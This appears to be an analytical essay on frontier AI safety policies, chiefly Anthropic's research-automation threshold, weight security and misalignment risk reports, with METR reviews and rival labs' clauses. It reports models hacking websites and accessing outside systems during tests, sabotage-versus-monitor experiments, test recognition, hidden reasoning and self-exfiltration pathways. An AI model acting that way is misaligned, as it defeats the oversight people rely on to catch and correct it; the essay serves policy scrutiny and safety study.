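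The test of speed is harder to settle. Anthropic has to compare current progress with the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, but METR used a period that may have been unusually slow for the company. If it was, doubling that period's pace would not double Anthropic's best. METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes other developers' models, and METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read the published findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

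Readers cannot resolve this for themselves because of Anthropic's redactions. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, which would help show whether the acceleration will last. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing methods for faster research could worsen the problem that the threshold is about. But it also means that a company can safely publish less about its progress toward the threshold as it gets closer.

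### Why the trigger fires late

A rate of progress is a lagging indicator, meaning that it shows a change only after the change has been under way for some time. Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025. By the time METR published its estimate in November 2026, Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would have made in roughly two at its old pace. If the company had waited for this estimate before halting, it would already have had the products of a year's acceleration.

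Reviewing the evidence adds to the delay. METR published its opinion of the July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date in question. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months of ordinary progress in those sixteen weeks. The company publishes its Risk Reports only every three to six months, but it also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed.

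OpenAI's late sign has a more severe form of the same weakness. If each new generation takes four weeks and the company waits three months to be sure the pace will last, it will have built three more generations by then. This is presumably why OpenAI also lists an early sign.

Anthropic can act sooner because the word "expect" in its definition lets it count progress it foresees. It relied on forecasts when it declared the threshold met on 10 November. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement, and an official who would rather not stop can wait for better data without obviously breaking the policy.

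Some measures should change before the overall pace of AI development does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The share of research done by AI could climb for months while slow training runs and shortages of computing power held back the overall pace. Anthropic has not tied any of its safeguards to a particular value of this share, so for now it only informs the public.

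The 2023 policy used the sixfold safety margin in its tests to account for delay. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in version 2.0, saying the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. That may well be true, but having no margin is risky when nobody knows the right size.

### The company as judge of its own threshold

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to each Risk Report, including its conclusion about the threshold. They also propose any changes to the definition, but the board must approve them.

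If they conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic must obtain a full external review when the public report is significantly redacted. If they conclude that it has not, a review is optional unless the Trust asks for one. Some of Anthropic's promises about competitors also depend on this finding. These consequences give a company a reason to answer "not yet" for as long as it can, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was investigating. Commercial incentives could also favor answering "yes", since investors may like to hear that a company's research has doubled in speed.

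Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy. Anthropic says it plans to embed several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR's investigation was a partial step towards this, but METR depended on Anthropic for the data and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR also had no power to declare that the threshold had been met.

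One objection to the changes in the definition is that Anthropic moves the threshold whenever it gets close. The dates seem to give this objection some support. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the entry-level threshold was becoming difficult to rule out, and it replaced the whole policy later that month. On 8 July it decided that the threshold would not be reached if the pace of research stayed steady, however much of the work AI was doing. In its August Risk Report, which covered the models it had one week after that change, Anthropic said that its research had not yet doubled in speed.

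Anthropic describes the April revision as mostly clarification, with some substantive changes to match its original meaning, and says that the July revision addressed a gap people had noticed in discussion. These explanations are believable, because no company had ever had to measure such a thing and any first definition would have needed revision. Parts of the current wording are also quite easy to satisfy, since Anthropic only has to expect the doubling and automation only has to be a plausible cause. This makes it unlikely that the company was trying to put the threshold out of reach.

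Dropping the entry-level threshold is harder to defend, because it would probably have been reached before a doubling of progress, and staff could have tested for it without waiting a year for a trend to appear. One could argue in favor of the change that a model able to do a junior researcher's job is not very dangerous in itself, and that the old threshold would have triggered expensive precautions too soon. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it has not added any.

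## Weight security as a condition for continuing

Developers' policies mention the security of model weights more often than any other safeguard. METR found measures for it in eleven of the twelve frameworks it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Theft of a model's weights is dangerous because the developer can't monitor the thief, refuse their requests or close their account, as it can with a customer. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

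### The ASL-3 Security Standard

At its entry-level research threshold, Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic said this standard should protect the weights against criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers and some of its own employees. It also covers state hackers who use the same broad methods on many targets. It does not cover the ten or so non-state groups with resources similar to a state's, or states that single out Anthropic, for example with new kinds of attack or by recruiting an employee.

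Anthropic left these attackers out because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. This is plausible for biological weapons, since a state can hire its own experts, but less convincing for AI research, because a government with its own AI programme might gain a lot from a model that can do a junior researcher's job.

To meet the standard, Anthropic has to work out how an attacker might reach the weights, restrict access to them, check the software and hardware it builds with, watch for intruders, and have outside experts try to break in. It expected this to require the work of 5–10% of its employees.

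Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the standard. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic can therefore meet the standard without being able to stop an ordinary engineer who works with the weights from stealing them.

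Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger. For biological weapons, it mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's refusals) than through theft. For the entry-level research threshold, it said the danger came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company on their own, which generally did not depend on stolen weights.

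This makes the policy's limit on training look rather odd. Anthropic had promised not to train equally capable models until it met the security standard, which was a defence against theft, although the company expected sabotage. The affirmative case was supposed to deal with sabotage, but the limit on training did not clearly depend on that case. Access controls and monitoring may catch a misbehaving model as well as a thief, but an AI agent with a researcher's access to the weights is quite similar to the insiders that Anthropic had just excluded.

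### Why the first threshold added no security duty

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of a company announcement. Version 2.2 still described all of Anthropic's models as needing only ASL-2, so the company narrowed the standard less than three weeks before applying it. One could suspect that Anthropic narrowed the standard to one it could meet, but its stated reasons concern only the threats and may be the whole explanation.

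Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) connects the protections to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Research automation was not the reason Anthropic activated them. Under version 2.2, Anthropic also had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards if it could not show that a model was far enough from that ability.

When Anthropic said in February 2026 that the entry-level research threshold was becoming difficult to rule out, ASL-3 security had been in force for about nine months. Crossing the threshold would therefore not have required a new security standard, and the limit on training would not have halted training. The main new duty was the affirmative case.

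This is partly how an if-then commitment should work, because the company had its safeguard ready in advance. Anthropic had also planned to be at or near ASL-3 security once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which it treated as an early checkpoint for research automation. But the episode is poor evidence about whether Anthropic would stop for lack of security, since it never had to choose between stopping and continuing without the required security. The next threshold, dramatic acceleration, would have been a harder test, because versions 2.1 and 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for it.

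### RAND's security levels

RAND's levels are separate from Anthropic's, despite the similar names. RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers a system could probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
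| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated weight storage, specialised hardware, four independent layers |
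| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

ASL-3 provides less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3. At SL3, even people authorized to work with the weights should have to use software that makes copying difficult. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and RAND described them as one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

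At SL4, a company can no longer rely on software alone for its most important protections. For example, RAND recommends hardware that limits how quickly data can leave the system holding the weights. Such a limit can slow theft while still letting answers through, because large models take up terabytes and their written answers are tiny. If the hardware let out one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy one terabyte, giving the security team time to notice. RAND also recommends confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, but this was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

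Other SL4 measures affect the whole organisation. The company would audit the code in its hardware, ban unauthorised devices, vet its investors, occasionally test employees' integrity and prioritise preventing leaks over its other goals. Some of RAND's experts thought that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed even more about SL4 as a whole. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

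SL4 may also be too low for research automation. It is meant to defend against operations that leading states can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and a company whose models can automate AI research could easily become a top-priority target. Such a target would need SL5, which RAND said in 2024 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for that level.

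Most companies are probably well short of either level. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that perhaps a few had started on SL4. She noted that no company states its level publicly, so her estimate is only an informed guess.

### From requirement to recommendation

Anthropic tightened its security requirement for research automation before making it optional. In version 2.0 of its policy, the company required at least ASL-3 security and expected to need more. When it added the ASL-4 requirement in version 2.1, it thought an even higher standard might be necessary. When it replaced the policy in February 2026, it had not yet set out in detail what ASL-4 security involved.

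Version 3.0 made security roughly equal to SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry, and version 3.4 keeps this arrangement. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that a developer past the research threshold make a strong argument that weight theft will not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by leading states and malicious employees with the highest level of access. Anthropic also recommends controls that apply even to the chief executive. This is much more demanding than ASL-3, and it covers the insiders that Anthropic excluded in May 2025.

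But Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendation regardless of what its competitors do. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central records of its important AI development work, and have AI systems search those records for signs of theft or sabotage. Except where its promises about competitors apply, the security condition has changed from a requirement to halt if security is inadequate, (T ∧ ¬S) → ¬D, to a safeguard plan, T → W.

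Even a company that follows the recommendation would have a lot of discretion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. RAND's levels limit this discretion a little, because they come with published lists of measures that an outsider could check. But RAND offers the lists as guidance, and Anthropic says only that the right level would be "roughly in line" with SL4.

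### What the security projects have achieved

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to choose one to three of its research projects, which it calls "moonshots", by 1 April, and on 2 April it reported that it had started two. One was a small-scale model of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls. The other was a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights. It protects against someone secretly altering or replacing a model but does little to prevent theft.

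Anthropic had planned to list the components needed for the first project and estimate their costs by 15 May, but ten days before the deadline it moved the date to 30 September so that it could put the staff and money into more general security improvements. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its old targets, records that the company had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

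Those doubts also apply to the isolated network that Anthropic's earlier policy suggested as an interim measure. It might have worked for a model the company had put aside, but perhaps not for one its researchers used every day.

In October, Anthropic said it had broadly achieved the main aims of both projects. For one, it had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would slow down its work, and started to introduce some of the controls it had listed. It had not focused on the physical controls, and it only had plans to run models in isolated environments. For the other, it had built a working prototype that checks the source of a model's answers. While building it, Anthropic began adding digital signatures to all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault.

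The main security goal still on the roadmap is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. That is almost eight months after Anthropic declared its research threshold met. The company had said that automated research was plausible by early 2027 and that it expected to have achieved most of its goals by then, so this one was always likely to come late. The public roadmap omits the full list, and none of its goals is to reach SL4.

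### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes security a condition for further development as well as for use. If a model reaches one of the critical levels for machine-learning research, the company considers further development acceptable once the weights have the recommended level of security. It requires its other safeguards only for external release and high-risk internal use. Security alone is therefore enough for development to continue, as it was under Anthropic's old limit on training.

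Google DeepMind can also continue below the recommended security level if it judges its security adequate for another reason. One possible reason is that its security is at least as strong as that of other models with similar capabilities. If every leading developer had weak security, each could use this reasoning to call its own security adequate. Another possible reason is that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks, in which case Google DeepMind would not need to secure them.

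For misuse risks, the April 2026 revision introduced the Security Level 2+ standard, which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this change but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

OpenAI's equivalent is the set of security controls it requires when a model reaches High for self-improvement. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company tightened its restrictions on network access and permissions in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. These measures are meant to contain a model rather than keep thieves out, but the two tasks overlap because a model that can get out might take its weights with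 it.

### Whether secure weights make it safer to continue

Anthropic's explanation of the May 2025 change contains a serious objection to relying on this condition. If the danger is sabotage by models inside the company, protecting the weights from outsiders leaves most of that danger in place. Securing the weights also doesn't stop a company from using its models to build better ones as quickly as it can. In October 2026, Anthropic said governments might need policies aimed directly at the pace of AI development, because automated research could move faster than safety measures and "speed itself" could become a risk.

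The main reply is that a company cannot safely slow down if a rival can steal its work. Suppose a developer has a nine-month lead and pauses for six months to finish its safeguards. If its weights are secure and its rival keeps to the same pace, the developer resumes with a three-month lead. If the rival steals the weights on the first day of the pause, it has the developer's best model and six months to improve it. If that model can also do AI research, the rival may progress faster than before. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) makes part of this argument, warning that leaks of research methods could erode technological leads and make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain.

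The reply seems right, but it shows only that security is necessary for a useful pause. A company with excellent security and no way to detect sabotage would still have a strong reason to stop.

Strict security might also slow research down a little. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels, and researchers who have to work through restricted interfaces will probably run fewer experiments. This slowdown would be useful to anyone worried about acceleration, but it also gives a company in a race a reason to delay the security work.

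Even SL5 would leave part of a developer's lead exposed. Weights are large files that a company can keep in a few places, but the ideas behind them are in code, documents, messages and people's heads. RAND found 44 ways to steal such ideas, and noted that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. A model that automates AI research would produce more of these ideas, so a company could protect every copy of its weights and still lose much of its lead.

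## The affirmative case about misalignment as a condition for continuing

The affirmative case was Anthropic's other main condition, meant to deal with sabotage by the company's own models. The idea comes from safety cases in engineering.

A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that a drilling platform is safe enough to operate. The operator breaks this down into supporting claims, such as that a fire in the machinery could not reach the living quarters, and gives evidence for each. In British waters, the operator may not run the platform until a government regulator accepts the case.

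Anthropic said in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, its announcement of version 2.0, that safety case methods had inspired its new assessment processes. It adopted the practice of supporting claims with evidence, but the people who had to be persuaded worked for the company.

### What the policy required and what it recommends now

In version 2.0, Anthropic wanted accountability for both the reasoning behind the "strong affirmative case" and the way the company carried it out. By version 2.2, Anthropic required the case to explain how the company had reduced the risks "to acceptable levels". The case would describe the models' capabilities, how well aligned they seemed, the safeguards in place and how the company had reached its conclusion.

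In Version 3.4, Anthropic turns the requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry. It recommends that a developer past the research threshold make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, either because they have no dangerous goals or for some other reason. It also calls for "very high evidentiary standards", since the models might have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic itself plans to assess its models' alignment systematically at this threshold and publish the results.

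Anthropic recommends a similar argument at its separate threshold for sabotage. It expects to keep following this recommendation but does not guarantee that it will. It says an early case can be fairly simple and rely heavily on what models cannot do.

The argument that a model is too limited to cause serious harm is easier to test, since a developer can give the model a task and watch it fail, but this argument stops working as models improve. The developer then has to argue from behaviour that the model could cause serious harm but shows no sign that it would. That is harder to establish if the model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's reports since 2025 have gradually moved towards this second argument.

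### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind, on Claude Opus 4, for practice. It had already decided that the model was below the research threshold, so the result did not affect what its policy required. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible". By sabotage it meant misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

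Anthropic supported this by saying that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during such tasks. It also thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

In SHADE-Arena, a test of concealment, Opus 4 had to complete a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without getting caught. When it could reason in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In another test, it had to sabotage machine-learning research without being noticed by a weaker model monitoring it. It generally either sabotaged the work so obviously that the monitor would catch it or did the work adequately. Anthropic was not very confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability in these tests.

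Anthropic then went through nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model hiding flaws in code to help later models or copying itself out of the company's control. It was least able to rule out a model leaking company secrets to harm Anthropic, but it also considered this pathway the furthest from a direct catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. METR saw the unredacted report and interviewed key employees, and Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's comments. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 and 9.

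METR's main remaining disagreement was about concealment. A model might act on a simple misaligned motive without writing it down, so the absence of such motives from its written reasoning is weak evidence that it has none. Anthropic had also admitted that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in that reasoning. METR still thought hidden motives were unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

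By the time Anthropic finished the report, it had two newer models that the argument did not cover, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and both had shown signs of recognising tests. This delay matters little in a practice exercise, but a company using such a case to decide whether to continue would need to finish it before moving on to the next model.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 report

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had judged this model to be below the entry-level research threshold too. But it was getting harder to rule out that models had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible response to that uncertainty, although Anthropic planned from the start to publish the report shortly after launch.

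This time Anthropic began by claiming that its training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals and that its tests had found no evidence of any. It thought Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. It also argued that the model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult. The pilot's claim about unreliability on tasks longer than tens of minutes was no longer a main one.

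The evidence on concealment had become less reassuring. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at quietly completing suspicious side tasks, a skill at which Opus 4 had failed badly. Anthropic later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in Anthropic's report had undetected problems.

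In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals, because the model might recognise that Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial. METR also said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

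Experience of this kind is good evidence about a model's risk, but a company can't use it to decide whether to release the model in the first place. It never becomes available for a model that stays inside the company.

In April, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it would need to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low.

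### The argument in August 2026

Anthropic's August Risk Report contains the most detailed version of the argument so far. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model the company calls Model 2. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), reconstructs the report's reasoning step by step.

Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it already knows about and the kinds it does not. It then divides the unknown kinds into pervasive misalignment, which would show up across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. It breaks down the risk from each kind as follows:

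risk = chance that it exists × harm if nothing stops it × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total risk is the sum of the three results. Anthropic rates most of the terms in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Share that safeguards fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
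| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | Rated together with chance | Low |

Most of these ratings also depend on the claim that the models probably cannot undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. That claim rests on the models' limited capabilities. In tests, they were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave.

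The ratings for known and pervasive misalignment rest mainly on observed behaviour. Anthropic had seen its models misbehave, but thought they were trying to do well at their tasks and had found no sign of secret plans. It had not seen severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models with similar training. When it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, they misbehaved in obvious ways. But a lack of warning signs is good evidence only if the models could not have hidden them, so this part of the argument also depends on the claim about capability.

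Anthropic has less behavioural evidence about context-dependent misalignment, because its tests may never create the situation in which a model would misbehave. For this kind of misalignment, it also argues that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the situation that triggers misbehaviour could simply be one where the model is confident that nobody is testing it.

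The figures in the last column depend on monitoring, access controls and human review, which Anthropic expects to catch a misbehaving model before it succeeds.

The expected harm depends heavily on the claim about capability, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.1% of what the tendency could do unchecked. If the claim is wrong and the model is good at acting covertly, both numbers get worse, because clean test results are weaker evidence of safety and the safeguards catch less. With a 10% chance and safeguards that prevent only half the harm, the expected harm is 5%, or fifty times as much.

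Anthropic also has to argue that its list of pathways, now eight, is good enough, and that nobody is likely to have engineered misalignment on purpose. The LessWrong post describes both arguments as unsatisfying. According to the post, the case for the list is essentially that Anthropic tried its best to think of pathways and found these.

There is some evidence that Anthropic can miss serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz cites a test in which the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its old records. This does not show that the models were hiding anything, but if the company can overlook hacking that a model makes no special effort to hide, it should put less weight on having seen no sign of a secret plan.

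Anthropic was also relying on its own models for some of the evidence. One Claude model examined training tasks for incentives to seek power, and Claude also reviewed the report. In February, the company had used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade some of the tests on Opus 4.6. The warning in version 3.4 about suspect evidence is therefore already relevant, though these models are probably not good enough at deception to do much tampering.

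Anthropic raised its overall misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", as the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also notes. It attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, but thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Mowshowitz agreed with most of the individual claims, at least for now, but found the supporting arguments weaker than expected and leaned towards calling the risk "medium".

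### What failure would look like

A regulator can reject an oil company's safety case, but under version 3.4, Anthropic's case goes to its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who also decide on any resulting development or deployment plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers' models already create.

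Anthropic has not said in advance what level of risk would be too high. Version 2.2 required "acceptable" risk but did not put a number on it. The pilot team could not agree on a probability, and chose the title "risk report" partly because the report described the existing risk without claiming to have reached a predetermined level. Mowshowitz complains that the August report's ratings also lack strict definitions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what evidence would have changed "low" to "medium", or whether "medium" would have stopped anything.

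With a fixed limit on risk, development could continue only while the risk did not exceed that limit. Version 3.4 instead has Anthropic explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Even if this is a condition for continuing, it requires only that the benefits outweigh the risks, and Anthropic estimates both. Anthropic could then accept a growing risk as long as it thought the benefits were growing too, which seems likely with more capable models.

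Nobody knows how to calculate the probability of sabotage precisely, and a company under pressure could adjust its estimate to fall below any numerical limit. These are good reasons not to set one, but Anthropic could still say in advance which findings would defeat its argument. In 2025, METR suggested that the company identify the evidence its conclusion depended on. In March 2026, METR observed that Anthropic had never said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals.

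### When METR found the evidence inadequate

The closest example of a failed argument is in the section on automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and METR criticised the section in May.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which covered anything below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

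Five employees first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but pointed out that following up only on the more worrying answers could make the risk look lower than it was.

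METR (2026) accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and published a second version of the review that assumed the correction. In that version, METR dropped one significant and one minor issue but still found the evidence inadequate. By August, Anthropic had a better test, which measures how often a model can find the cause of research problems the company has already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Readers can therefore tell what result would count against the company's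 conclusion, which they can't do with the misalignment argument.

The review does not seem to have slowed development. METR started work on 6 March and sent Anthropic the finished review on 27 April. Opus 4.6 was in public use the whole time, and Anthropic had already moved on to Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR had no reason to ask for a halt, since it agreed that the risk was very low. Still, Anthropic had continued for months based on an inadequate argument, and the only visible consequences were criticism and an expected correction.

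### Whether a company can fail its own case

The obvious objection is that a company judging its own argument will always accept it. In the comments on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a reader says that a chief executive has a huge incentive to deploy models, because holding back could endanger the company. Another replies that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer only approve or reject a written report on whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the incentive would still discourage rejecting that report. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so outsiders ultimately have to trust the company.

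One reply is that Anthropic publishes its reasoning, so outsiders can attack it. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld. In August, for example, it revealed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons had had a gap for eleven months. It then raised its rating of that risk for February from "very low" to "low". The disclosure is evidence of the company's honesty, but it also means that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved a rating that was too favourable.

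Outside reviewers are a stronger check. Version 3.4 requires that they have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships there, and that the Trust approve them. They see nearly everything and publish their disagreements. But they usually give their views after the decision, because Anthropic sends them the report around the time it goes to the board, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. The policy does not specify what happens if the reviewers reject the report's conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review in May but did not, and METR hopes to end that arrangement. The Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about it.

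Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees. These employees may be the best-placed critics, since they know how the company works and can spot a misleading description of it. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. However, a weak argument that the two officials accept in good faith is not clearly a breach. Many of these employees presumably also own shares in the company.

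The assessments probably influence how Anthropic uses its models. Before using Model 2 widely inside the company, Anthropic reviewed the risks and tried the model in places with better controls. The review was short, consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic also had no plans to release Model 2 to the public. This may have been because the company designed it for internal work.

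Requiring an affirmative case could stop development only if someone were willing and able to reject the case. OpenAI has proposed safety cases for its own training runs, so it will also have to decide who judges them. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. It also says that no well-established organisations yet exist even to review its Risk Reports.

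## Clauses that let a company continue because of its competitors

A company that cannot show its own models are safe enough may still be allowed to continue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies under which a rival's behaviour can change the safeguards they need before continuing.

METR suggested such a clause when it proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023, warning that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. The clause, quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), would let a developer keep scaling if it thought the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

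### Earlier clauses at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". In the company's example, quoted by Williams and Freund, a "clearly bad actor" is scaling so recklessly that it will probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless someone stops it, and AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would probably not have qualified.

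Version 2.0 made the exception much broader. Under the wording Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. It promised that if it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

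This made the conditional halt depend on competitors as well, though Anthropic still had to stop unless it found that a careless rival had reached the threshold or soon would.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. If a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the changes, mentions only rivals that release such a system. A release is much easier to confirm, since outsiders can test a public model but can hardly inspect one that a competitor uses only for its own research.

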